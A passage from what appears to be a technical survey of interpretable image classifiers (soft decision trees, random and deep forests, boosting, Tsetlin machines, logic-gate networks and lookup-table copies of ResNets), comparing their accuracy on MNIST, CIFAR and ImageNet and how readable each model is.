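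They interpret that smallest tree in detail. One node separates 4s from 9s by the horizontal stroke at the top, and another separates 3s from 5s by a short vertical stroke. These weights are easier to interpret than a softmax template because each set makes a narrower distinction. But the 16-node tree has 10.19% error, worse than softmax regression. The more accurate 37-node tree has more than twice as many images of weights to study.

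### Soft decision trees

A hard test can't be trained by gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks, because a tiny change in a weight either does nothing or sends an image down a different branch. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, made the routing probabilistic instead. At node i, the probability of going right is

p_i(x) = σ(β(w_i · x + b_i)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

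The weights w_i form a learned filter the same size as the image, and β controls how sharp the decision is. If the value inside σ is 2, the image goes right with probability 88% and left with probability 12%. Multiplying the probabilities along a route gives the probability of reaching its leaf. Each leaf stores probabilities for the ten digits, which are the same for every image.

Frosst and Hinton chose the depth, then trained all the filters and leaves together. The training objective compares each leaf's stored probabilities with the correct answer, giving more weight to leaves that the image is likely to reach. Early versions got stuck because some nodes sent nearly every image down the same branch. In that range σ is almost flat, so gradient descent makes little progress. They fixed this by penalising uneven use of the two branches, halving the penalty at each successive level because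 a node near the bottom may have good reason to split its images unevenly.

The tree can predict by averaging all its leaves or by using only the most probable one. Averaging was slightly more accurate, but the explanation then involves every filter in the tree. The paper therefore uses the single leaf, so the explanation is just the filters and decisions along the path to that leaf. In an example tree of depth 4, a node that only has to separate 3s from 8s has a filter that detects ink in the two gaps that would have to be closed to turn a 3 into an 8.

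The list of filters along the chosen route can be an incomplete explanation when decisions are uncertain. Suppose the root sends an image left with probability 55%, and the left child splits that evenly between two leaves, giving each 27.5%. If the right child sends everything to one leaf, that leaf has 45% and is chosen, even though the root gave the left side a higher probability. The filters on the route to that leaf don't explain the result unless the reader also knows about the even split on the left. A high β makes such cases rarer.

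The depth-8 soft tree reached at most 94.45% accuracy on MNIST when trained on the labels, while a convolutional network reached 99.21%. Frosst and Hinton then distilled the network into a tree of the same kind, using targets that combined the true labels with the network's predictions, and accuracy rose to 96.76%. This roughly halved the gap, from 4.8 percentage points to 2.5, and cut the tree's error rate from 7.0 times the network's to 4.1 times. Distillation also added about 2 points on board positions from the game Connect 4 and 3 points on numerical descriptions of printed letters, neither of which consists of photographs or scans.

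Without distillation from a neural network, soft trees were no more accurate than hard oblique trees, which reached 94.74% at the same depth. A depth-8 soft tree has 255 filters and about 200,000 parameters, more than three times as many as LeNet-5. Explaining one prediction takes only eight of those filters, but they contain 6,272 weights. Distillation improves accuracy without adding parameters, but it requires first training a black-box model as the teacher. The bilinear model of Pearce and colleagues reached 98.05% without a teacher.

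### Forests and boosting

Single trees are unstable, since replacing a few training images can change an early split and everything below it. A random forest uses this instability by growing many trees and averaging their predictions. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the images, and each split is chosen from a random subset of the pixels. The size of that subset is typically the square root of the total number of pixels, which is 28 on MNIST. The trees therefore make partly different mistakes, and averaging reduces their effect.

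*Deep Forest* (Zhou and Feng, 2017) reports 96.80% accuracy on MNIST for a random forest of 2,000 trees. *Improved Multiclass AdaBoost for Image Classification* (Zharmagambetov, Gabidolla and Carreira-Perpiñán) reports 96.95% for a forest of 100 trees with about a million parameters. Increasing that forest to 1,000 trees raised accuracy only to 97.16%, with 10 million parameters.

Boosting trains its trees one after another. AdaBoost, the best-known version, gives each training image a weight and raises it when the latest tree gets the image wrong, so that image counts more when the next tree is trained. The final prediction is a weighted vote of all the trees. Gradient boosting instead fits each new tree to reduce the error left by the sum of the previous trees.

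Very simple trees have to be combined in large numbers. The boosted model with 7.7% error in the MNIST table used 50,000 one-pixel stumps for each digit, according to Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali. Deeper trees are more effective. The AdaBoost paper reports 1.94% error for XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting program, with 10,000 axis-aligned trees of depth 8. Boosting oblique trees gave 1.92% error with only 30 trees and 1.72% with 100. But the set of 100 has 7.9 million parameters, compared with XGBoost's 615,000, so the number of trees alone greatly understates its complexity.

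A sum of trees is also much harder to read than one tree of the same total size. Rambhatla, Jones and Chellappa (2021), in *To Boost or not to Boost*, proved that the sum can have far more distinct outputs. Two trees with 64 leaves each can produce 64 × 64 = 4,096 different sums, while a single tree with 128 leaves has 128 outputs. Their boosted models for MNIST and CIFAR-10 add up 20 trees of 64 leaves, which allows about 10^36 combinations. Many of these never occur, but a single tree equivalent to the model would still be too large for anyone to read.

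These models also use designed inputs, so their results don't count as raw-pixel accuracy. Each node tests a Haar-like filter, a difference in brightness between rectangles. Rambhatla and colleagues prepared 2,912 such filters for CIFAR, each applicable to any of three colour channels, and 3,512 for MNIST. Training only selects a filter and a threshold. Most of these tests are still easy to read, as they amount to an oblique node whose weights are all +1, −1 or 0. On both CIFAR sets, as single trees grew, they kept improving on the training images but got worse on the test images. The boosted trees kept improving on both training and test images.

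### Deep forest

Zhou and Feng asked whether a model could have many layers without being a neural network. Their deep forest, also called gcForest, first slides windows of three sizes over the image, from about 7×7 to 14×14 pixels on MNIST. Every patch becomes a training example with the label of the whole image, even when the patch is blank. Two forests learn to classify the patches, and their estimated class probabilities become new inputs. A 14×14 window fits at 225 positions, so two forests with ten classes produce 4,500 numbers per image.

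A cascade of further forests then processes these numbers. Each level has eight forests of 500 trees, and every forest outputs a share for each of the ten classes. The next level receives these 80 values along with its other inputs. Training adds levels until accuracy on held-out images stops improving.

Deep forest scored 99.26% on MNIST, slightly above LeNet-5's 99.05%. Without its sliding windows it scored 98.02%, so the windows removed more than half of the errors. The windows use raw pixels, with no hand-designed features, but they build in the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, as convolution does.

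The deep forest's results on CIFAR-10 were much less impressive. Zhou and Feng report an accuracy of 61.78% with the standard settings, 63.37% with five window sizes, and 69.00% with gradient-boosted trees at the last level. An ordinary random forest reached 50.17% and softmax regression 37.32%, which supports the rough figure of 40% for a weighted sum. For comparison, they list 83.00% for AlexNet and 93.57% for a ResNet. The best deep forest is 24.6 points less accurate than the ResNet and makes nearly five times as many errors. Zhou and Feng found that larger models tended to be more accurate, but they lacked the computing resources to test much larger ones.

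The table shows the cost of each improvement to a reader. All sizes are for MNIST.

| Model | Help beyond pixels and labels | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel tree (CART) | none | 88.05% | – | about 900 leaves |
| Sparse oblique tree | none | 94.31% | – | 37 nodes, perhaps 80 weights each |
| Soft tree | none | 94.45% | – | 255 filters of 784 weights |
| Soft tree, distilled | a trained network's predictions | 96.76% | – | 255 filters of 784 weights |
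| Random forest | none | 96.80% | 50.17% | 2,000 trees |
| Boosted one-pixel trees (XGBoost) | none | 98.06% | – | 10,000 trees |
| Boosted oblique trees | none | 98.28% | – | 100 trees, 7.9 million parameters |
| Deep forest | sliding windows | 99.26% | 61.78% to 69.00% | 3,000 trees for the windows, 4,000 per cascade level |

The sparse oblique tree is the only step that greatly improves accuracy while also making the model smaller. Every later step except distillation adds weights or trees. In deep forest, even the individual tests no longer have a direct meaning. A node in the cascade may test the share of 3s that an earlier forest estimated for one patch, and tracing that number back to pixels means following 500 trees.

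### Harder images

Zharmagambetov and colleagues found that boosted trees performed poorly on 64 ImageNet classes when given pixels directly. They instead gave the trees the outputs of a trained convolutional network, so the resulting 10.65% error rate is weak evidence of what trees can learn from images on their own.

*Decomposing Visual Classification* (2025) classifies CIFAR-10 images and German traffic signs using trees of plain-English questions, which a language model drafts and a person corrects. The traffic-sign tree has 65 nodes and starts with the sign's main shape, then covers details such as whether a triangle contains an exclamation mark. These questions are far easier to follow than pixel thresholds, but a vision-language model, itself a black box, answers them from the image.

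## How accurate are if-then rules learned by Tsetlin machines?

Every path through a decision tree is an if-then rule, but all the paths share the test at the root, so a poor first split affects every rule. A Tsetlin machine learns its rules separately and classifies by combining their votes. *The Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, 2018) built the method from Tsetlin automata, simple counters that M. L. Tsetlin developed in the Soviet Union in the early 1960s.

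### Rules that vote

The machine accepts only bits, so a program first classifies each pixel as lit or dark. For MNIST, a pixel commonly counts as lit if its brightness is above 75. The basic conditions that a rule can contain are called literals, and each pixel supplies two of them, "this pixel is lit" and "this pixel is dark". MNIST's 784 pixels therefore give 1,568 literals.

A clause joins some of these literals with "and", so it fires only if all of them are true of the image. Each class has its own clauses, half of which vote for the class when they fire and half against it. A class's score is its votes for minus its votes against, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. Many versions also give each clause a whole-number weight.

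Unlike a weighted sum, a clause can depend on a combination of pixels. In the three-by-three bar puzzle, a horizontal bar never lights two pixels in the same column. Three clauses, one for each column, can therefore recognise every vertical bar if each requires two lit pixels in its column.

### How a clause learns

Each clause has one automaton per literal, and each automaton stores a whole number from 1 to 2N. The clause includes the literal if the number is above N and leaves it out otherwise. Training changes these numbers only by adding or subtracting 1.

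The training algorithm goes through the labelled images and gives the clauses two kinds of feedback. For a clause that votes for its class, they work as follows:

- Type I feedback comes from images of the class. If the clause fires, literals that are true of the image move up one step, and false ones move down with probability 1/s, where s is a setting called the specificity. If the clause does not fire, every literal moves down with probability 1/s.
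- Type II feedback comes from images of other classes, and only matters if the clause wrongly fires. Every left-out literal that is false of the image moves up one step. Once one of them enters the clause, the clause no longer fires on that image.

For clauses that vote against the class, the two kinds swap roles.

The example clause has two pixels and six-state automata, where states 4 to 6 mean "include". At first it contains only "pixel 1 lit". The table shows how one update affects it in two cases.

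| Literal | State before | After an image of the class (pixel 1 lit, pixel 2 dark) | After an image of another class (both lit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pixel 1 lit | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| pixel 1 dark | 2 | 2, or 1 with probability 1/s | 3 |
| pixel 2 lit | 3 | 3, or 2 with probability 1/s | 3 |
| pixel 2 dark | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Either update changes the clause to "pixel 1 lit and pixel 2 dark". The first adds another detail from an image the clause should recognise, and the second adds a condition that rules out an image it wrongly matched. If pixel 1 is dark in the next image of the class, the clause does not match, and training begins to move its literals towards removal.

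The specificity s controls how detailed the clauses become. In Granmo's original design, Type I feedback takes its upward steps with probability (s − 1)/s, though many programs always take them, as in the table. With the original probabilities, an included literal is as likely to move up as down when its clause matches 1/s of the class's images. Setting s to 10 therefore favours clauses that match about a tenth of the class, and a higher s gives longer clauses that match fewer images.

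The threshold T stops all the clauses from learning the same pattern. Each clause receives Type I feedback with probability (T − v)/2T on an image of its class, and Type II feedback with probability (T + v)/2T on an image of another class, where v is the class score, limited to between −T and T. With T at 50 and a score of 30, an image of the class updates about 20% of the clauses. At a score of 50 it updates none, so the clauses can learn images that the machine does not yet recognise.

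### Matching patches instead of whole images

Like a template, a clause over the whole picture can stop matching when the digit moves by a pixel. *The Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, Glimsdal and colleagues, 2019) instead applies each clause to small patches. A 10×10 window fits into an MNIST image at 361 positions, and the clause fires if any of those patches matches. When the program gives a clause feedback, it picks one of the matching patches at random as the training example.

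Each patch also includes bits that encode its position, so a clause can require the pattern to lie in a certain part of the image. This helps with digits, where a loop at the top suggests a 9 and a loop at the bottom suggests a 6. A clause without position literals can match anywhere, much like a convolutional filter followed by a pooling layer that keeps only the strongest response. However, the machine has only one layer of clauses, so only the final vote combines small patterns into larger ones.

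### Accuracy on digits and clothing

Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo (2026), in *torchtsetlin*, compared six software libraries for Tsetlin machines. They fixed the protocol in advance, used previously published settings without tuning them, and recorded the accuracy after the last pass through the data instead of the best accuracy from any pass. With 2,000 clauses per class, their library scored 97.90% on MNIST with a flat machine, whose clauses cover the whole image, and 99.11% with a convolutional one. The other libraries' flat machines scored between 97.97% and 98.21%.

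The flat machine's 2.1% error rate is about a quarter of softmax regression's and close to that of 10,000 boosted trees. The convolutional machine is about as accurate as LeNet-5, even though it receives only one bit per pixel. Using more clauses improves accuracy only slightly on digits. Granmo and Glimsdal's team raised accuracy from 98.82% with 250 clauses per class to 99.33% with 8,000, and Thambawita and colleagues saw no clear gain between 1,000 and 64,000.

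On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the convolutional Tsetlin machine in the library comparison scored 90.06%. Granmo and colleagues had reached 91.18% with four times as many clauses. They listed 92.00% for a ResNet, but a well-trained ResNet can probably score higher.

Tsetlin machines need so many clauses partly because one false literal stops a whole clause from voting, so slightly different collars or sleeves need separate rules. In *Fuzzy-Pattern Tsetlin Machine*, Hnilov (2025) let a clause cast a weaker vote when some of its literals are false. This version scored 93.19% on Fashion-MNIST with 20 clauses per class, and 94.68% with 8,000 clauses and altered copies of the training images. However, its inputs were the outputs of fixed edge-detection filters, not raw pixels.

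The reduction in clauses also makes the model look simpler than it is. The 20-clause version allows about 200 literals per clause, and a version with two clauses per class allows 1,200. Hnilov set the number of literals that may fail to match equal to this limit. A clause within the limit therefore adds one vote for each matching literal, so it acts as a template with equal weights instead of an if-then rule.

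### Accuracy on colour photographs

Tsetlin machines for colour images commonly compare each colour value with several evenly spaced cutoffs, an encoding called the colour thermometer. Helin, Jiao and colleagues (2025) say in *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* that a single convolutional machine usually reaches 60% to 70% on CIFAR-10, depending on its size. Theirs had 2,000 clauses per class and scored 65%.

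Granmo's 2023 paper *TMComposites* combines several machines that receive differently encoded versions of the same image. It divides each machine's class scores by the range of scores that machine produces, then adds the results, so a machine has more influence when its scores for an image differ widely between classes. Granmo found that a machine using thresholded pixels did well on large shapes, while one using colour thermometers did well on coloured textures. Four machines with individual accuracies between 57.0% and 63.5% reached 75.1% when combined.

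In *An Optimized Toolbox for Advanced Image Processing with Tsetlin Machine Composites*, Grønningsæter, Smørvik and Granmo (2024) expanded the composite to 22 machines and reached 82.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy of some of these machines when trained without mirrored copies of the images.

| Input to the machine | Raw pixels? | 2,000 clauses | 64,000 clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
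| Colour thermometer, 5×5 patches | yes | 64.5% | 75.4% |
| Colour thermometer with cutoffs fitted to the image | yes | 62.0% | 73.3% |
| Each value compared with a weighted average of its neighbours | borderline | 57.9% | 70.2% |
| Canny edges | no | 48.7% | 60.6% |
| Histograms of oriented gradients | no | 64.2% | 67.5% |
| All 22 machines together | mixed | 79.5% | 82.8% |

Some of this preprocessing brings back hand-built features. Canny's method smooths the image, measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel, and keeps only thin, connected edges. Histograms of oriented gradients, or HOG, record which edge directions are common in each small block of the image. These two hand-designed methods account for four of the 22 machines. Comparing a pixel with its neighbours is a milder step. It still produces one bit per pixel and colour, but it also removes differences in lighting,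 which a learner would otherwise have to handle.

Hand-built features help, but most of the accuracy doesn't depend on them. Removing the HOG machine from Granmo's four-machine team lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 71.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.2% to 50.3% on CIFAR-100. Grønningsæter and colleagues did not report the larger team's accuracy without its edge and HOG machines, so the best result that clearly uses raw pixels is 75.4%, from the single colour-thermometer machine. This is well above the best deep forest's 69.00%.

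The raw-pixel machine scores 18.7 points below EfficientNet-B0 trained from scratch and makes about four times as many errors. The full team, which contains 1.4 million clauses, scores 11.3 points below EfficientNet-B0 and makes about three times as many errors.

In *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep*, Granmo, Abdelwahab and colleagues (2025) instead gave one machine several encodings of each image at once. It scored 70.28% on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.42% for a convolutional machine given only thresholded pixels, and they attribute the gain to the extra encodings. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the new machine had no such advantage, it was slightly less accurate than the convolutional one.

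### Faces, and the missing ImageNet result

The closest match with a modern network comes from CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling". In *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*, Shende, Granmo and colleagues (2025) trained a machine with 25,000 clauses on seven of the 40 attributes. Its F1 score was 86.56%, compared with 88.07% for a ResNet-50. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true cases that the model finds. The machine's accuracy was 86.50%, 2.3 points below the network's 88.82%, so it made about 1.2 times as many errors.

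This task is much easier than CIFAR-10 in some respects. The faces are aligned, so eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same place in every picture, and each answer is yes or no. Shende's team also selected a balanced subset, because Tsetlin machines are very sensitive to attributes that are rare or very common. The team tuned the Tsetlin machine's settings but describes no such tuning for the ResNet, which may have narrowed the gap.

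Tsetlin machines seem to have no published results on ImageNet, although Granmo and colleagues named it as future work in 2019. Long training time is one likely reason. Helin's team needed five minutes for each pass through CIFAR-10, and training time grows in proportion to the number of images and patches. ImageNet has 26 times as many training images, and at 224×224 each one has 55 times as many 3×3 patches, so a pass would take about five days on the same hardware. The clauses needed for the extra classes would add to that. Newer software is faster, so experiments on shrunken ImageNet pictures should be feasible.

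### What a clause looks like

A convolutional clause can be drawn as a small picture. The one below, from Granmo and colleagues, belongs to the digit 4. It shows the lower nine rows of a 10×10 patch, where 1 means the pixel must be lit, 0 means it must be dark, and a dot means it doesn't matter.

```
· 1 1 · 1 · 1 · · ·
· · · 1 1 1 · · · ·
· · · · · 1 1 · · ·
· 0 0 0 · · 1 · · ·
0 0 0 · · 1 · · · ·
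0 0 0 0 · 1 · 0 · ·
0 · 0 0 · 1 · · 0 ·
0 · · 0 · · · 0 · ·
0 0 0 0 · · · · 0 ·
```

The pattern looks like the crossbar of a 4 meeting the stem, with empty space below the bar. Its position literals let it match at only 20 of the 361 places in the image. The clause is easier to interpret than a softmax template because it lists exactly which pixels must occur together, and a reader can check any image against it by hand.

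But this model has 8,000 such clauses for the digit 4 and 80,000 in total. The same stroke may also occur in some 9s, in which case other clauses have to outvote this one. Shende and colleagues point out that a single clause can't explain a prediction without the others it interacts with. With thousands of clauses to read, it is unclear how many a person could follow.

They therefore combine the clauses into one picture. For a given image, their program takes every firing clause that supports the class, draws its literals where it matched, multiplies them by the clause's weight and adds everything up. The MNIST pictures resemble the digits, and the CelebA pictures reproduce parts of the faces in colour. Unlike a neural network's heat map, the picture is made of conditions that the model tested. However, adding them up hides which pixels had to occur together, which is the information that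 distinguishes a clause from a weighted sum.

The picture also leaves out the clauses that vote against the class, which can matter just as much. Helin and colleagues counted the clauses that fired for one CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship. Every class, including "ship", had clauses voting against it, and the animal classes had the most. The evidence that the photograph did not show an animal was much stronger than the evidence that it showed a ship. "Automobile" was a close second to "ship".

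## Can a network of logic gates match a convolutional network?

A Tsetlin machine has a single layer of rules, whereas a logic-gate network has many layers of logic gates. Each gate takes two bits and returns one, which becomes an input to gates in the next layer. Two bits have four possible combinations (00, 01, 10 and 11) and a gate gives 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) groups them into four kinds of AND, four kinds of OR, two kinds of XOR ("exactly one input is 1" and its opposite), four gates that pass on one input or its opposite, and two constants.

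Computer chips are built from such gates, and most research on these networks aims at fast, cheap hardware rather than readability. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to train them by gradient descent, and the trained networks classified more than a million MNIST digits per second on one processor core. The design also makes every operation readable, because the network has no weights and a four-line truth table describes what each gate does.

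### Training a gate

Gradient descent works by making small changes, but a logic gate can't change slightly, because it either is an AND gate or isn't, and its inputs are 0 or 1. Petersen and colleagues made both the choice of gate and the inputs continuous during training.

Each input to a gate represents the probability that the bit is 1. If a and b are the probabilities for two independent bits, AND becomes a·b, the probability that both are 1. OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. When a and b are each 0 or 1, these formulas give the same answers as the ordinary gates.

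Each node has sixteen adjustable numbers, one per gate, which softmax turns into probabilities. The node outputs the average of all sixteen gates' outputs, weighted by those probabilities, instead of using a single gate.

Suppose a node's inputs are 0.9 and 0.8, and its mixture is 70% AND, 20% OR and 10% XOR. The three gates give 0.72, 0.98 and 0.26, so the node's output is 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.726. If a higher output would make the correct label more probable, training raises the number for OR, whose output is above the node's, lowers the number for XOR by almost as much, and hardly changes the number for AND. Over many images, most nodes settle on a single gate.

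Before training starts, a program picks two inputs for each gate at random from the layer below. These connections stay fixed, and training changes only the gates.

The gates in the last layer are divided equally among the classes, so a network with 1,000 output gates and ten classes has 100 gates per class. A class's score is the number of its gates that output 1, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. During training, the score is instead the sum of the gates' probabilities of outputting 1.

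### From a mixture to a circuit

After training, a program replaces each mixture with its most probable gate, leaving a circuit made only of logic gates. In the 2022 experiments, this step changed accuracy on MNIST by less than 0.1%.

The loss can be larger because the most probable gate isn't always the closest to what the node computes. Rüttgers and colleagues give the example of a node that is 40% "pass on a", 30% "pass on b" and 30% OR. For the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, it outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1. Rounding these values gives 0, 1, 1 and 1, which is OR, but the usual method keeps "pass on a", which outputs 0 for 01. The loss grows with depth. Rüttgers and colleagues instead store four numbers per node, one for each row of the gate's truth table, and round each separately. In a convolutional network with five times the usual number of convolutional layers, this raised CIFAR-100 accuracy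 by a factor of more than 1.3.

*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) proves that the errors from fixing each gate to its most likely function can add up, even when every gate is nearly certain. If 1,000 nodes are each 99% "always 0" and 1% "always 1", their outputs add up to 10 during training, which might be exactly the right score, but to 0 once each node is fixed. This example is artificial, and the loss in practice seems modest. In Gerlach's CIFAR-10 experiments with four convolutional networks, the best of five alternative methods beat the usual rule by only 1 to 1.8 percentage points.

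### Flat networks

The 2022 design is flat, meaning it receives the pixels as a list and ignores their arrangement. It reached 98.47% on MNIST with 384,000 gates. On CIFAR-10, its largest version, with 5.12 million gates, scored 62.14%. Softmax regression scores about 37% on that dataset, and the fully connected networks of Lin and colleagues, which also ignore the arrangement, reach about 70%.

Random wiring wastes many of the gates. Fojcik, Zioma and Armaitis (2025), in *LILogic Net*, gave each gate input a set of random candidate connections and selected among them during training. Their 8,000-gate network scored 98.45% on MNIST, almost the same as the 2022 network with 48 times as many gates. On CIFAR-10, a 256,000-gate version scored 60.98% with a twentieth as many gates as the 2022 network. These networks also trained on altered copies of the images, which the 2022 ones did not, but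 random wiring still did worst in the MNIST comparisons. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes a related design that learns both the wiring and the thresholds for turning inputs into bits. On CIFAR-10, learned wiring has made flat circuits much smaller but not more accurate.

### Sliding trees of gates across the image

Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, replaced single gates with small trees of gates that slide across the image like a filter. A tree with two levels reads four bits and computes

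f₃(f₁(a₁, a₂), f₂(a₃, a₄))

where training chooses each f from the sixteen gates. Their main networks use three levels, so seven gates reduce eight bits from a small window to one. A pooling step then joins the results in each 2×2 block with OR, so the block outputs 1 if the tree did so anywhere inside it.

This makes the three-by-three bar puzzle very easy. The same AND gate reads a pixel and the one below it at every position, and an OR combines all the results. The output is 1 for a vertical bar in any column and 0 for any horizontal bar.

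The CIFAR-10 network alternates trees and pooling four times, which shrinks the image from 32×32 to 2×2. Three layers of randomly wired gates and the vote follow. The network has 23 layers of gates in total, whereas the 2022 method had worked well only up to six. In deep networks with random starting mixtures, every node's output drifts towards 0.5, and the training signal fades as it passes back through the layers. The 2024 networks therefore start with about 90% of each node's mixture on the gate that passes on input a, so information gets through from the start of training. One large network reached 84.99% accuracy with this design. Its accuracy fell to 76.18% with random starting mixtures, to 81.45% without the OR pooling, and to 80.98% with single gates in place of the trees.

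On MNIST, the convolutional design reached 99.35% accuracy with 1.27 million gates, although it received only one bit per pixel. Its 0.65% error rate is lower than LeNet-5's 0.95%, so logic gates can match a small convolutional network on digits.

The CIFAR-10 results need more care:

| Network | Help beyond pixels and labels | Gates | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, random wiring | none | 5.12 million | 62.14% |
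| Flat, learned wiring | altered copies of training images | 256,000 | 60.98% |
| Convolutional, medium | none mentioned | 3.08 million | 71.01% |
| Convolutional, base | designed detectors and a teacher | 16.0 million | 80.17% |
| Convolutional, large | designed detectors and a teacher | 28.9 million | 84.99% |
| Convolutional, largest | designed detectors and a teacher | 61.0 million | 86.29% |

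In *ResoLUT*, Fojcik and colleagues too generously call the 86.29% network the strongest logic network trained from scratch. The three larger versions receive the outputs of fixed, hand-designed edge and curvature detectors, and were trained by distillation, using class scores from an ordinary neural network. The paper doesn't report how much the detectors and distillation each contributed to accuracy.

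The medium network is a cleaner test because it receives only thresholded pixels, with three cutoffs per colour channel. Its accuracy of 71.01% appears reproducible, since Gerlach trained networks of the same design and got between 70.49% and 71.44%. The medium network is 23 points less accurate than EfficientNet-B0 trained from scratch and makes 4.9 times as many errors. It is also less accurate than the best single Tsetlin machine on raw pixels, which scores 75.4%. The largest network is 7.8 points less accurate than EfficientNet-B0 and makes 2.3 times as many errors.

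Networks of larger lookup tables may be more accurate than networks of gates. Fojcik and colleagues list two networks of six-input tables, ConvLUT at 80.08% and FPGN-6-G at 82.9%. Their list doesn't show how the images were prepared, so these may not be raw-pixel results.

### Why larger circuits stop improving

Ordinary networks usually become more accurate when they have more filters per layer. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, found that convolutional logic networks soon stop benefiting from extra filters. They compared the trees within each layer by counting the table entries in which corresponding gates differ. Two trees of seven gates can differ in at most 28 entries. The average difference was only 3.05 entries in networks with 128 trees in the first layer, and fell to 1.86 with 512. Most of the added trees therefore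 use nearly the same gates as existing ones. The measure ignores which bits the trees read, so trees with similar gates may still respond to different parts of a pattern.

Park's team then divided the trees into groups and added a small logic circuit that picks one group for each image. CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 68.56% to 70.28%. With random, untrained gates in that circuit, accuracy still reached 69.35%, so nearly half of the gain came just from having separate groups.

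On Tiny-ImageNet, the same change raised accuracy from 10.55% to 13.35%. Random guessing would score 0.5%, and EfficientNet-B0 trained from scratch scored 60.54%. The network trails EfficientNet-B0 by 47 points, twice the gap on CIFAR-10, but makes only 2.2 times as many errors. Coarse inputs can't be the main cause of the gap, because the network received 127 cutoffs per colour channel, enough to distinguish 128 levels of brightness.

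The same paper reports 62.46% on CIFAR-100, surprisingly close to its CIFAR-10 result given that CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. Those runs added fixed feature detectors to the input, so the figure isn't a raw-pixel result. Flat logic networks without such detectors score about 30%, but the paper doesn't separate the detectors' contribution from that of the convolutional design.

Adding layers has not helped much either. In *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks*, An, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained flat, randomly wired networks with up to 150 layers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 50.56% with four layers to 47.91% with 150, even though the deeper network had 37 times as many gates. They attribute the drop to the random wiring. After a few layers, an early gate affects nearly every output gate. The outputs then push its settings in different directions, and much of the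 training signal fades or cancels out.

In their alternative wiring, each gate reads the previous gate in its chain and one bit from the original image. The chains never merge, so each gate affects only one output. Accuracy now rose with depth, from 53.59% with four layers to 56.50% with 150. The best results, 59.61% on CIFAR-10 and 30.60% on CIFAR-100, came from 10.24 million gates. The network was still less accurate than the flat one from 2022.

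Rüttgers and colleagues found another sign that wiring is the main limit on accuracy. Finer brightness cutoffs made a small convolutional network more accurate on CIFAR-100 but did not help a convolutional logic network. The extra bits contained useful information, but the logic network apparently could not use it because its connections were random.

### Copying a trained network into lookup tables

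*ResoLUT* takes its wiring from a trained network instead of searching for good wiring. Fojcik and colleagues train a ResNet and then replace its layers one at a time, from input to output, with lookup tables. Each table has four inputs, whereas a logic gate is a lookup table with two.

While a new layer of tables is training, the layers after it are still ordinary ResNet layers, and the layers before it are tables whose contents are fixed. The new layer therefore receives slightly inaccurate inputs and can learn to compensate. When the tables no longer had to match the output of the layer they replaced, an eight-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 92% to 90.68%.

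A ResNet layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. The converted layer compares and counts instead:

1. Each value in a 3×3 window passes through 15 cutoffs, which gives 135 bits for each input channel.
2. A small tree of tables reads 16 of those bits. Four tables read four bits each, and a fifth combines their answers.
3. All five tables vote. An output channel normally has 256 trees, so its count of 1s runs from 0 to 1,280.
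4. A scale and an offset, learned for each channel, turn the count back into a value like the one the ResNet layer would have produced.

The ResNet determines which bits each tree reads. Using 512 training images, a program measures how much each input channel contributes to each output channel and gives the influential channels more trees. It then picks bits for each tree at random, favouring those that correlate most strongly with the channel's contribution. This wiring stays fixed, and training changes only the contents of the tables. The network uses definite 0s and 1s throughout training, so it has no mixture to round off at the end.

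The other important feature is the residual stream. In a ResNet, each block of layers adds its output to its input, so the block can make a small correction, such as changing 5.2 to 5.5. A single bit can't represent a small correction, because it can only stay the same or flip. *ResoLUT* therefore passes whole numbers, each several bits long, between the layers of tables.

Doubling the number of trees in the 20-layer version raises its CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 95.59% to 95.66%. Both figures exceed the 94.06% that EfficientNet-B0 reaches when trained from scratch. The table compares teachers with their lookup-table copies at two depths.

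| Benchmark | Layers | Teacher | Tables | Gap (points) | Number of tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 96.81% | 95.59% | 1.22 | 6.39 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 56 | 97.10% | 95.11% | 1.99 | 17.68 million |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 81.20% | 78.16% | 3.04 | 10.00 million |
| CIFAR-100 | 56 | 83.44% | 78.87% | 4.57 | 18.60 million |
| ImageNet at 64×64 | 20 | 50.87% | 48.35% | 2.52 | 9.48 million |
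| ImageNet at 64×64 | 56 | 58.30% | 53.69% | 4.61 | 23.24 million |

Each converted layer adds a little error, so the accuracy gap between student and teacher grows with depth on every benchmark. On CIFAR-10, the 56-layer student is less accurate than the 20-layer one, even though its teacher is better. Depth also explains part of the wider gap on harder images, because the best student has 20 layers on CIFAR-10 but 56 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. When all students have 20 layers, the gap is smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100.

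### Trained logic and copied logic

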